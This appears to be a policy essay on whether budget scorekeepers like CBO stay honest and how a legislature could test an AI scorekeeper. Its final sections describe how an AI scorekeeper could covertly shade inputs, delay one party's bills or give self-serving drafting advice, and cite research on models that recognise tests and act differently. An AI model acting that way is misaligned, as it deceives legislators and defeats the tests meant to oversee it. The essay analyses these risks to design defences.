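gain from lying now > chance of discovery × value of future trust

Suppose each year of being trusted is worth one unit to the adviser, and the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending every year. Future trust is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or 9 units in total. The adviser will lie only for a gain of more than 9 units if every lie is discovered, or more than 4.5 units if half are. In a year the adviser knows is the last, any gain is enough.

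The stakes of the bills a scorekeeper has scored matter more than the length of its record. A hostile scorekeeper would report honestly on ordinary bills until one was important enough to sacrifice its reputation for. Its good reputation would also make a false estimate more effective, because more people would believe it.

Salonen and Wiberg point out that political actors often know a relationship must end but not when. An uncertain end is better for honesty than a fixed date because another year might always follow. But if critics raised the yearly chance of closure from 10 to 50 percent, the value of future trust would fall from 9 units to 1. Threatening to abolish a scorekeeper therefore weakens a dishonest employee's incentive to behave honestly, though an honest analyst never needed that incentive.

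### Lies that look like mistakes

Sobel's enemy knows the truth exactly, so the user can recognize a lie once events reveal the facts. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) dropped that assumption. They studied people who have inside information about an asset and can profit by misleading other investors, but whose information is sometimes wrong. A false announcement might then be an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain that they are dishonest.

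Ordinary forecasting errors can make deliberate ones hard to detect. Suppose an honest adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and a hostile one with equally good information reverses its answer in one of every ten reports. The hostile adviser is right 74 percent of the time. A user who began 80 percent sure that this adviser was honest would need about 260 reports, on average, to become 80 percent sure that it was hostile. If the adviser reversed every answer, three or four reports would usually be enough.

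It would be much too strict for the user to drop an adviser after one wrong answer, because only about one honest adviser in nine would get through ten reports without a mistake. Under that rule, Congress would have dropped CBO after the surplus forecast of 2001, along with every other forecaster who missed the end of the boom.

Ordinary errors in CBO's record would hide small lies, so even a proper audit would usually miss a modest slant. Benabou and Laroque (1992) concluded that markets may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify. The equivalent for a scorekeeper is to limit what its staff could gain from a false number, which is easier than detecting one.

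### Honest advisers who shade the truth

Both of these models assume that an honest adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether an honest adviser would want to do so. His adviser shares the user's preferences and cares only about good decisions, now and later, but the user suspects that the adviser might be a biased type who always pushes in one known direction.

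Suppose legislators are 80 percent sure that a scorekeeper is honest, but fear that it likes new social programs and would call any of them cheap. Cheap and expensive programs are equally common, and an honest office's evidence is right 75 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such offices, 800 would be honest and 200 biased. If a program is in fact cheap, 600 of the honest offices and all 200 biased ones would call it cheap, so trust in an office that does so falls to 75 percent, although the office was right. If the office wrongly calls the program expensive, trust rises to 100 percent, because a biased office would never have said that.

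An honest office whose evidence suggests that a program is cheap therefore has a reason to report that it is expensive. Doing so sacrifices a good decision today to keep legislators listening to later reports. Morris found that the office will tell the truth if today's decision matters enough compared with later ones. If later decisions matter much more, legislators learn nothing from the report, because they know about the temptation and ignore what the office says. They are not misled on average, since they allow for the distortion, but they lose the office's information.

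One of Morris's examples is a public figure who supports the Clinton health plan but does not want to look like a general believer in government intervention. CBO was in a similar position in 1994, when its director was Rivlin's former deputy and Democrats controlled Congress. An honest office might have leaned against the plan to protect its standing with Republicans. CBO could have done so undetected when it ruled that premiums belonged in the federal budget, because no later event could test that judgment. The accounts of the episode describe no such motive. But although the unfavorable score counts against a Democratic slant, an office worried about appearing to have one would also have published it.

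Morris's result depends on users suspecting bias in only one direction. In the models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque, the enemy wants the wrong decision, whatever it is, so no answer looks suspicious in itself and telling the truth does not hurt an honest adviser's reputation. Morris also considered users who fear bias in either direction. The honest adviser can then tell the truth if there are only two possible reports, but with more than two, Morris expected reports to cluster in the middle. CBO probably fits this last case best, since Republicans accuse it of favoring Democrats and some progressives accuse it of blocking their programs.

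In Morris's model, reputation still makes the biased adviser lie less often and helps the user find out which type the adviser is. It reduces lying most when the user is undecided about whether to trust the adviser. When trust is already very high or very low, one more report hardly changes it, so the biased adviser lies most of the time. The model implies that a biased director could misuse a scorekeeper that almost everybody trusts with little loss of trust.

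An unpopular estimate isn't proof of independence either. Chen and Ishida (2015) show in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, a reply to Morris, that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position out of concern for their reputations.

### Guarding a reputation for skill

An adviser with no political interest can still have a reason to misreport. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants only to seem well informed. The user later compares the report with what happened and updates their opinion of the expert's ability. Even so, the expert generally does not report truthfully.

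Their simplest case has two possible outcomes. Suppose everyone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a program will cost less than $50 billion, and an expert's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If the evidence points to a higher cost, the expert still thinks a cost below $50 billion is 63 percent likely, given the general view, and so has the best chance of looking competent by saying "below". An expert whose evidence points to a lower cost would also say "below", so the user learns nothing from the report. In this example, experts report truthfully only when the generally accepted chance of a cost below $50 billion is between 30 and 70 percent.

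When forecasts can take any value in a range, experts don't report truthfully except in special cases. If users take experts at their word, the experts tend to move their forecasts toward what everybody already expects, because extreme forecasts suggest poor information. Experts who know they are good have some reason to exaggerate instead, because bold forecasts suggest inside knowledge. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that adding competitors changes nothing if each expert has independent evidence, even when the experts care about their relative standing. In a companion paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modeled experts who speak one after another, and the later ones followed the earlier ones.

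People seem willing to give up some gains to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which leaders knew more than their followers about a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it. Leaders could only recommend investing, and they sometimes held back potentially profitable advice to keep their followers' trust. This helped followers whom the leader would otherwise have exploited, but a few worthwhile investments went unrecommended.

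### How CBO changes the payoffs

CBO's organization affects all three parts of the betrayal condition. Its analysts gain little from a false score beyond seeing a policy they like become law. They also have a lot to lose, since many stay for years and some for decades. Incentives are different for an analyst who hopes for a job in the next administration or a director who has announced a retirement date. The model would predict false scores in a director's last months, except that the people who produce the estimates expect to be there the following year.

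Several people also have to go along with a false score. If four people review an estimate and each has an even chance of noticing a distortion and objecting, the distortion gets through about 6 percent of the time, assuming their judgments are independent. If the four share a political outlook, as Republicans suspect CBO's staff does, in the worst case they could catch no more than one reviewer would, and the distortion would get through half the time.

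Published methods help with the temptation Morris described. He noted that the problem disappears if advisers can later prove what evidence they had. When CBO explains that it expected 70 percent of eligible people to claim a benefit and why, readers can see that a low score came from the evidence. Much of the work is harder to check, because choosing which earlier program to compare with a new one is partly a matter of judgment. Outsiders also cannot rerun models that depend on confidential tax records.

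Rival estimators make a slanted estimate more likely to be discovered. In 1977 Congress's auditor also found Carter's energy projections too optimistic, which made it harder to dismiss CBO's estimate as a personal quarrel. Rivals help less when forecasters are protecting their reputations for skill, because if they all stay close to the average forecast, none will expose the others.

### Caution and agreement

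CBO's forecasts are usually close to those of private economists, it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and its reports make no recommendations. These habits don't show on their own that CBO is honest, because an office that was afraid of criticism would behave the same way.

In the carers' benefit example, similar programs have a take-up of 70 percent, but a new survey suggests 90 percent. An analyst who considers the two sources equally reliable would honestly estimate 80 percent, which gives a score of $76 billion. If she worries about looking foolish, she might report 75 percent and $71.25 billion. Both estimates lie between the precedent and the survey, and nobody outside the office could tell whether the one she published reflected careful weighing of the evidence or fear of embarrassment. CBO's internal review also pushes estimates toward precedent, because it is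 easier to get a familiar assumption past reviewers than a new one.

The usual tests for bias would not show whether experts are guarding their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that such experts will still be right on average, because users learn to read their reports correctly. But the experts' private evidence would predict outcomes better than their published reports do. Researchers rarely have that evidence, but CBO could approximate the test by keeping analysts' first drafts and, years later, comparing both the drafts and the published scores with actual spending. If the drafts were consistently more accurate, review would be removing information. The test would miss any adjustments analysts made in their first drafts because they expected reviewers to object.

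Repeated errors in one direction, such as those in CBO's interest rate forecasts in the 2010s, are weaker evidence. Forecasters reluctant to stray from the consensus would have made such errors, but so would forecasters who honestly believed the same theory.

The Congressional Budget Office's rule against making policy recommendations gives readers less reason to suspect its scores, but it does not show that any particular score is honest.

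### Where the models fit badly

In the models, one adviser serves one user, who wants accurate advice. CBO is a whole office serving two parties, and members of both would often prefer a convenient number to an accurate one. Users in the models also revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, whereas partisans may discount the same score by very different amounts.

Morris assumed that users cannot commit in advance to a way of using the advice. Congress partly commits itself through its budget limits, although a majority can often get around them. Morris also noted that an adviser who likes telling the truth would be less tempted to distort. Budget analysis probably attracts such people, and an office that hires for fitness for the job and forbids advocacy should keep more of them than most offices do. If so, reputation is only one reason for CBO's honesty, and perhaps not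 the main one.

In all four models, the user sees what really happened after each report. This is their worst mismatch with CBO, because events rarely settle whether its score of a bill was right, as the attempts to audit single laws showed. A bill's results are therefore unlikely to expose a lie in its score, and the betrayal condition would predict far more lying than anyone has found evidence for. Either other restraints prevent most of the lying, or some of it has gone unnoticed.

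Reputations can still change when nobody observes outcomes, but the changes are less useful. Suppose the legislators in Morris's setting never learn what the program cost. When the office says "cheap", their trust falls from 80 to 67 percent, since 400 of the 800 honest offices would say so along with all 200 biased ones. When it says "expensive", their trust rises to 100 percent. If most of the bills an office scores fail, it would gain trust by being harsh on whichever side people suspected it of favoring, whether or not the harshness was justified.

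## What an AI scorekeeper would have to show

An AI system would have no reputation at first, but a legislature could test it in ways it cannot test people. For example, legislators could have the system score the same bill a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers.

### How Congress uses AI now

Congress has tried using AI to summarize bills, an easier task than scoring them, with poor results. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members and writes the summaries, has a backlog. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that CRS had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3 percent of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, as FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* reported.

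That figure is hard to interpret because it covers six models tested over two years, probably including some from 2024 that are now several generations old, and doesn't show how the newest performed. It also combines summaries that were wrong with summaries that were badly written. Still, anyone can check a summary against the bill, while a score depends on facts the bill does not contain, such as how many people will claim a benefit. CRS plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal year 2027. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for specialized, confidential models and five data scientists and developers.

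CBO's plans for AI are modest so far. Swagel included AI platforms in his 2027 budget request and said CBO was developing further AI governance rules. In April 2026 he told senators he hoped AI tools would let CBO "get deeper into the backlog" of requests for cost estimates, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026). He did not describe AI producing a score.

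CBO's backlog is a good reason to try an AI scorekeeper. CBO (2026) counted 779 published cost estimates and thousands of requests for technical assistance in 2025. For the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization act alone, it checked whether each of 3,563 proposed amendments would affect direct spending or revenue. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites lawmakers from both chambers who complained in 2023 that slow scores were holding up the farm bill.

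Groups outside Congress have gone further. RAND's podcast *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026) describes AI tools that parse the tax code line by line and link each provision to tax forms and to the people and companies it affects. Another RAND tool mapped the 634 edits that the 2025 tax law made to the U.S. Code. It flagged the law's well-known tax breaks and less noticed changes to Medicaid and farm programs. The tool identifies provisions to examine, but RAND took the cost figures for them from CBO. PolicyEngine, a model of US taxes and benefits, uses ordinary code for the calculations and AI to explain them, according to Digital Government Hub.

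RealClearPolitics' *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026) links to a Washington Post opinion piece from November 27, which argues that CBO will face more competition than ever and that this will be good for both Congress and CBO. Competing models are already useful in drafting. CRS has begun using two open-source tax models, one from Yale's Budget Lab and one from the Policy Simulation Library, to help congressional offices early in the process. But CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) stresses that these estimates have no official status and that the Joint Committee on Taxation remains Congress's revenue estimator. Cheaper estimates alone will not end the Joint Committee's monopoly, because Congress decides whose estimates are official.

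ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasting, does not cover cost estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it by asking models and people for the probability of future events and averaging the squared errors. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to something that then happens has an error of 0.3, which squares to 0.09. In October 2025 the institute reported that a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters averaged about 0.08 and the best model, GPT-4.5, about 0.10. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and the institute's trend line suggested that models would catch up in late 2026, so the gap may have closed. Even if a model matched the best humans, it would have done so on questions with clear answers, most of them due within months. A cost estimate covers ten years and depends on a baseline that nobody can observe.

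### A written mandate and a fixed model

A legislature would have to write a mandate before testing an AI scorekeeper. The mandate would specify what to estimate, the baseline, the budget window, how to treat interest and economic effects, and the order in which to serve requests. Because a chatbot will readily answer a member who asks whether a bill is a good idea, the mandate would also bar policy recommendations, as CBO's founders did.

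Without a mandate, whoever runs the system makes these choices, perhaps differently for each bill. RAND's retirement study shows how much the choice of time period can matter. Jeffrey Wenger, who helps direct RAND's budget work, says that a proposed government savings plan for workers without a pension would pay for itself over 25 years, because fewer retirees would need Medicaid. A ten-year score would miss nearly all of that saving. Either score could be produced honestly, but a legislature free to choose the period for each bill could make many bills look affordable. Choices that seem like bookkeeping can have even larger effects. CBO says that its ten-year deficit projection would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller if it did not assume that yearly appropriations continue.

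A scorekeeper's mandate cannot cover every case. When its usual rule produced an odd baseline in 2022, CBO consulted the Budget Committees. A legislature could test whether an AI system would also consult lawmakers by giving it bills that the rules do not cover. A bad system would pick an answer without mentioning the gap. The legislature could run the same test with vaguely drafted bills. CBO had to predict how the health department would choose drugs for price negotiation under the 2022 law, and an AI system should list each prediction of that kind so that readers can object.

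The model must also stay the same. Suppose the carers' benefit scores at $66.5 billion in March and $71 billion in May, after the supplier updated its model and the sponsor amended two clauses. Nobody could tell which change raised the estimate. The legislature could detect the model's effect by having the system score the same 50 old bills every month, since any change in those scores would come from the model.

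Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question, because it chooses its words partly at random. One way around this is PolicyEngine's division of labor, in which the AI would read the bill and propose inputs, such as 10 million eligible people and 70 percent take-up, and ordinary code would do the arithmetic. Anyone could then rerun the code, get the same $66.5 billion and dispute the inputs.

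CBO already sets a fairly high standard for openness. It links to 24 public code repositories and reports releasing 51 data files in 2025. An AI scorekeeper might struggle to match that, because companies rarely publish their best models and often retire old versions. If the supplier withdrew the version used in 2027, nobody could check in 2030 how it had chosen the inputs for its estimate of a law still in force. The legislature would need either a contract that preserved a working copy or a model with public weights (the numbers that training produces).

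### Shadow scoring

A candidate's first real trial would be shadow scoring, in which it scores new bills alongside CBO without any authority. Old bills would be almost useless as a test because CBO posts its estimates online and a model has probably read many of them. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that the language model GPT-4o could recall exact values of economic statistics from before its training data ended, and that telling it to ignore what it knew did not reliably stop it.

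The trial should use bills written after the AI's training data ends. The AI should have no internet access and should deposit its score with a clerk before CBO publishes. Memorization would show up as a gap in accuracy between old bills and new ones. If the AI's scores were typically within 4 percent of CBO's for bills from 2024 but 30 percent away for bills from the current month, it would have been repeating memorized scores.

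An AI scorekeeper could match CBO without being right, because a developer could train a model to imitate CBO's habits, including its tendency to overestimate federal spending. The bills on which the model and CBO disagree would be more informative. Suppose they differ by more than 20 percent on 60 bills in a year and 10 of those bills become law. If early spending turns out closer to the model's figure in seven cases, that would be weak evidence, because a coin toss would do at least that well about one time in six. Shadow scoring could expose an incompetent model within months, but showing that one was better than CBO would take years.

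### Ranges that match the outcomes

CBO usually publishes a single figure, but in January 2026 it told a member of Congress that it expected to provide a range of estimated effects for a bill on payments for cancer drugs and other complex therapies.

An AI system could easily calculate ranges by rerunning an estimate with many different inputs. The official score could remain one number, with the range published beside it. But the ranges would be of little use unless they were calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside them at the stated rate. If a system gives 80 percent ranges for 100 quantities, about 80 outcomes should fall inside. If the errors were independent, a calibrated system's count would usually be between 72 and 88. A count of 60 would mean that the system was overconfident.

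A candidate could pass this check by giving very wide ranges, so the legislature should also compare their width with that of a simple benchmark, such as ranges based on CBO's past errors on similar programs. The test would have to use quantities that agencies count, such as first-year enrollment or the number of applications. Good ranges for those would be encouraging but would not guarantee good ranges for year nine.

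Reruns also can't reveal everything. If the model assumes that take-up will be between 60 and 80 percent, a thousand runs will produce costs between $57 billion and $76 billion. None will produce the cost at 40 percent take-up, which might happen if the application form is worse than anyone expected.

### Scoring the same bill under two party labels

The legislature could test an AI system for slant without waiting for any law to take effect. It would have the system score 200 bills twice each, changing only the sponsor's party. For each bill, it would subtract the score with a Democratic sponsor from the score with a Republican one and express the difference as a percentage of the cost. The carers' bill might score at $66.5 billion with a Democratic sponsor and $67.8 billion with a Republican one, a difference of 2 percent. Another bill might score 4 percent lower with a Republican sponsor.

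A candidate that ignored the label would have differences averaging close to zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of their average is:

5 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.35 points

An average of about twice that, 0.7 points, would count as more than luck.

| Bills scored twice | Slant the test would detect half the time | Slant it would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
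| 25 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 779, CBO's output in 2025 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

For a law the size of the 2025 tax act, 0.7 points is about $24 billion. An audit of 40 enacted laws could easily miss a $400 billion slant. The paired test is much more sensitive because each bill's true cost is the same under both labels, so the comparison doesn't depend on it. Scoring each bill ten times under each label would make the test more sensitive still, to the extent that the differences came from the model's randomness.

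A test can miss a slant that exists. If the measured average difference is 0.5 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2. The legislature should set a limit beforehand, say 1 point either way, and approve a candidate only if the whole plausible range falls within it. With the same margin of error, an average of 0.5 would fail and an average of 0.2 would pass.

It should also count every attempt. A version with a true slant of 1 point would pass by luck about once in 44 tries. A developer who could submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh bills, would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting at least one approved.

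The test measures only how the candidate reacts to the label, so it can miss a serious bias. Suppose the candidate underestimates how many people will claim each new benefit. Its cost estimate for each one would be too low, but the same under both labels. The average difference would therefore be zero, even though the error would help the party that proposes more benefits.

Testing candidates on pairs of opposite bills would catch some of this. One bill might raise the carers' payment from $1,000 to $1,100 and the other cut it to $900. If each $100 change in the payment moves take-up by one percentage point, the increase costs $0.81 billion a year and the cut saves $0.79 billion. If a candidate estimated a cost of $0.9 billion and a saving of $0.6 billion, its estimates would be biased toward higher or lower spending, depending on which figure was wrong, and its operators would have to explain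 the difference.

Opposite leans can also cancel out. A candidate might score Republican health bills and Democratic defense bills 3 points too high and still have an average lean of zero. Checking each subject separately would reveal this, but with 25 bills per subject, the test would usually miss leans below 2 points.

Finally, the text of a bill often reveals which party wrote it. If a test puts a Republican's name on a bill to expand Medicaid, the model may ignore the name, or detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. The test therefore works best with routine bills that either party might have written.

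### Political lean in language models

Research on the political lean of language models gives a legislature reason to run these tests, though most of it concerns opinions rather than estimates. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived most of the models as leaning left. Asking the models for neutral answers reduced the perceived slant.

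That study measured how answers looked to readers, while companies have tried to measure how evenly their models treat the two sides. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models matched requests from opposing political perspectives and compared the quality of the replies. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the main grader, so a rival might reasonably want to repeat it. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, by its own definition of bias.

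Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, came closest to the paired label test. They had four models evaluate thousands of statements, with and without a named author. The models mostly agreed with one another when they saw no author. When the researchers attributed the same text to a Chinese person, the models, even the Chinese model DeepSeek, agreed with it less. The experiment shows that a label can change a model's judgment of identical text, but it does not show that a sponsor's party would change a cost estimate, where the model has data and a method to follow.

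A model's opinions may also matter less than they seem to. A model could favor a carbon tax and still estimate its revenue correctly, as many economists do. Even a model that declines to take sides could be biased by optimistic studies of one party's programs in its training data. All these tests covered models from 2025 or earlier, and developers often retrain their models, so a legislature would have to test the exact version it planned to use.

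An AI scorekeeper would also have to expect accusations of bias, whatever the tests found. In November 2026 RealClearPolitics published an essay asserting that search engines and AI have a structural tilt to the left, and that this "is not a matter of opinion". Morgan Griffith, the congressman who tried to abolish CBO's scoring division in 2017, said at the CRS hearing that he loved AI, but he was among those who worried about partisan answers from chatbots.

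### Drafts, testimony and changes to the model

CBO keeps its work on unpublished proposals confidential so that committees can revise them in private, but in fall 2025 somebody gained access to some of its emails. It expected to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2026. An AI system would create new ways for drafts to leak. The supplier might store them on its own servers or train a later model on them, and a chairman's confidential plan might then appear in that model's answers to a lobbyist.

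Committees could test whether the system leaks confidential drafts by planting a distinctive invented provision in one, such as a tax credit for lighthouse keepers over 70, and then asking the system about such credits from unrelated accounts. If its answers mentioned the provision, the drafts were leaking. But the test would not reveal an employee of the supplier who read the drafts and kept quiet, so the legislature would also want the model on its own computers, with logs showing who had opened each draft.

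Someone also has to answer for the scores. In 2025 CBO testified at five hearings and published answers to 37 written questions, and its director met more than a hundred members of Congress. An AI system can produce an explanation on demand, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the score. Members could check by changing the input given as the reason. If the explanation for the cost of the carers' bill is 70 percent take-up, setting take-up to 60 percent should lower the score by $9.5 billion, and if the score barely moves, the explanation was wrong.

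When a score turned out to be wrong, a named director would have to take responsibility, publish a correction, as CBO did for Medicare's drug coverage in 1989, and find out which other scores had the same fault. Without a director, users would find errors one at a time, and each would look like an isolated glitch.

The last requirement is a rule on who may change the model. A small adjustment could help a chairman more than any public argument. Lowering expected take-up by three percentage points in every benefit program would cut the score of the carers' bill by $2.85 billion, and nobody reading that score alone would notice. By contrast, Lindsey Graham adjusted the baseline openly in 2025.

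The operators could expose hidden adjustments by rescoring the 200 test bills after every change and publishing the effect on each type of bill. If a change lowered the estimated cost of tax cuts by 6 percent and affected nothing else, the party opposing the cuts would know to ask why. Changes could take effect only with a new baseline, and never while a reconciliation bill was pending, except to correct an error that both parties' senior Budget Committee members acknowledged. That exception could cause deadlock, since the party that benefits from an error has a reason not to acknowledge it. In that case, publishing the score with and without the correction would be better than letting the majority choose.

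The company that supplies the model would also need scrutiny. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Whatever the merits of those standards, a company with large federal contracts has a reason to please the president, and a scorekeeper that licensed its model from such a company would depend on the executive branch in a way that CBO does not.

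### AI inside CBO

The simplest arrangement is for CBO to use AI as a tool. CBO already has legal access to agencies' data, a director who testifies and a reputation that took fifty years to build. It is mainly short of analysts' time, which AI might save. A CBO analyst who finds a mistake in the AI's work can also correct it before anyone outside sees it.

Analysts who relied on AI might stop looking for mistakes. If everyone reviewing an estimate consulted the same model, and it had misread the bill, they might all miss the error. Members of Congress would also find it harder to tell which part of a score came from an analyst's judgment. And a single embarrassing error would give critics a new reason to dismiss everything else CBO publishes.

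Suppose 5 percent of the 3,563 defense amendments, or 178, would affect direct spending or revenue, and an AI system used to sort the amendments misses 2 percent of those 178. Analysts could concentrate on the amendments it flagged and save weeks of work, but about four with budget effects would get through. That might be acceptable, since tired people miss things too, but CBO would first have to measure its own analysts' error rate.

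### A separate AI-based institute

A new institute could be more open than CBO has ever been by making every score reproducible and logging every change from its first day. CBO acknowledges that members who do not lead committees want more analysis than it can provide. An institute whose estimates cost almost nothing could help them, or estimate the cost of parties' plans before an election, as the Dutch bureau does. It would also score the same bills as CBO, which would make a slant in either office easier to find.

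A new institute running an AI scorekeeper would have every weakness of a fiscal council. Somebody would have to appoint its head, fund it and guarantee its access to data, and Hungary and Canada show how those arrangements can fail. Getting data would probably be the most immediate difficulty. Even CBO recently lost information on the incomes of student-loan borrowers, because the Education Department began getting it from the tax authorities and the law does not let CBO see tax records for that purpose. An institute without permission to use government records would have to estimate from public surveys, and a better model would not fully make up for the poorer data.

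The institute would also depend on a company with its own interests. AI developers would benefit from tax credits for data centers, for example, so a score of such a credit from a developer's own model would look suspect even if it were accurate.

### Many competing scorers

The Washington Post piece welcomed competition among scorers. Members could get estimates within hours, compare them, see which assumptions drove the differences and spot an outlier at once. No single office could hold up a bill, and one hostile appointment could not corrupt all the scorers.

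If there were several AI scorekeepers, legislators would choose among them. Suppose a bill's true cost is $100 billion and ten honest scorers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 percent. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates would be about $69 billion and the highest about $131 billion. Sponsors would quote the lowest and opponents the highest. Averaging the estimates would help, but it would also give partisan scorers a reason to exaggerate, as Mark Meadows's 2017 proposal would have.

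Ten scorers might also be less independent than they seemed. About 90 percent of the House's spending on AI services went to one company, and scorers built on a few companies' models would tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the lowest estimate would average about $90 billion, so shopping around for a low estimate would gain less. But the scorers' close agreement would look like confirmation, even though all ten could easily be wrong by a fifth in the same direction.

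CRS's use of outside tax models points to a workable compromise. Members get quick, unofficial estimates while they are drafting, and one official number still decides whether a bill breaks the rules. An independent institute could work on the same terms for several years, since shadow scoring requires no authority, and Congress could later decide whether its record justified a larger role. Meanwhile, CBO could start by testing an AI on the defense amendments, because each needs only a yes or no and CBO's analysts already produce answers to check the AI's against.

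## How a trusted scorekeeper's standing could be exploited

A lobbyist who claims that a bill would cost $475 billion has to persuade members of Congress that the figure is right. If an official scorekeeper publishes the same figure, the budget rules apply to it whether or not members have read the reasoning behind it. This makes the scorekeeper's standing valuable to anyone who can influence its estimates.

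An AI scorekeeper could exploit its own standing if training had left it with aims that its users don't share. The company that built or owns the system, the party in power, or an outside intruder could also exploit that standing. No legislature has an AI scorekeeper, so the evidence comes from laboratory tests of AI models and from what has happened to human estimators.

### A 5 percent understatement

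Suppose a committee has a spending limit of $490 billion and its bill would cost $500 billion. An accurate score would put the bill $10 billion over the limit. If the scorekeeper understates the cost by 5 percent, the score is $475 billion and the bill appears to be $15 billion under the limit.

The government later spends $500 billion, and the scorekeeper explains that more people claimed the benefit than it expected. Many honest scorekeepers have given the same explanation. If honest scores have errors with a standard deviation of 20 percent, as in the earlier audit example, an honest office would score this bill below $490 billion about 46 percent of the time.

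A scorekeeper that understated every bill's cost by 5 percent would raise that chance only to about 56 percent. An exploiter would do much better to estimate each bill honestly first and lower the estimate only when that would get the bill under the limit. With a 5 percent understatement, it would change only estimates between $490 billion and about $516 billion. It could score every other bill honestly, and those scores would add to its reputation.

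An audit of enacted laws would almost certainly miss a slant confined to a few estimates. If the scorekeeper skewed its estimates for two of one party's 20 laws by 5 points, the average error for that party's laws would move by half a point, and an audit of that size usually misses a slant below 12 points.

Overstating a cost is even safer. With a 5 percent overstatement, a bill that would cost $480 billion scores at $504 billion and exceeds the limit. If the committee then drops the bill, no one can check the score against an actual cost.

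### Routes that need no false result

The scorekeeper could produce an estimate of $475 billion instead of $500 billion without falsifying any calculation. The estimate might be the product of the number of eligible people, the share who claim the benefit and the average payment. Lowering each by 1.7 percent lowers the total by 5 percent. The share who claim the benefit might fall from 70 percent to 68.8 percent, which few reviewers would question. Anyone who reran the published code would get $475 billion again, because the distortion is in the inputs.

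A scorekeeper can also influence legislation by choosing which bills to score first. CBO had 395 bills waiting for a score in the fall of 2026, 40 percent more than six months earlier, according to Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026). At its 2025 rate of 779 published estimates a year, CBO would need about six months to clear them. A scorekeeper that kept moving one party's bills to the back of the queue could delay them past the end of a session, even if every score it published was accurate.

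CBO limits its own discretion over which estimates to do first by consulting committees and congressional leaders. An AI system might finish each estimate in minutes, but people would still have to review the results, so estimates would wait for review instead. If the system also decided which estimates people reviewed first, it would have the kind of discretion that CBO limits through consultation.

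A third way to exploit this standing is to advise the people who write the bill. Suppose committee staff ask how to get their $500 billion bill under the limit, and the system suggests an anti-fraud provision, crediting it with $12 billion in savings when the true figure is $2 billion. The bill would then score at $488 billion but cost $498 billion. If the system later scored the provision by the same method, its advice and score would match, which would make it look competent. Because drafts are confidential, nobody could easily check whether it gave the other party equally useful suggestions.

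CBO's analysts advise the drafters of bills and then score those bills. CBO Director Phillip Swagel told House appropriators that this technical assistance kept committee meetings on the 2025 reconciliation bill on track. A single AI system could advise on every draft in Congress, whereas CBO divides the work among analysts by subject.

The loss of human staff would make all of these routes harder to detect, and it could happen without anyone deciding to abolish CBO's analysts. If a tenth of a staff of 268 left each year and Congress didn't pay to replace them, fewer than half would remain after seven years. The remaining analysts might be unable to rebuild a model of the health insurance market from scratch. Congress then couldn't check the AI system's health scores or easily replace the system, even if members had begun to doubt it.

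### An AI system with aims of its own

An AI system that aimed to get a particular bill passed could argue for it, but as the official scorekeeper it could also get the bill past a budget limit through its cost estimate. Developers cannot look up a model's aims, so they rely largely on how it behaves in tests. This works only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, which may not hold if it can recognize a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

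In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested. The edits changed how often the models acted covertly, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). A model that behaves honestly because it thinks somebody is watching may therefore behave differently in use. But the paper also cites a 2026 study of models with publicly available weights, in which similar edits had small effects at most.

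Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions it, but that count can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11 percent to 2.3 percent, so the usual measure would have made the newer model look less aware.

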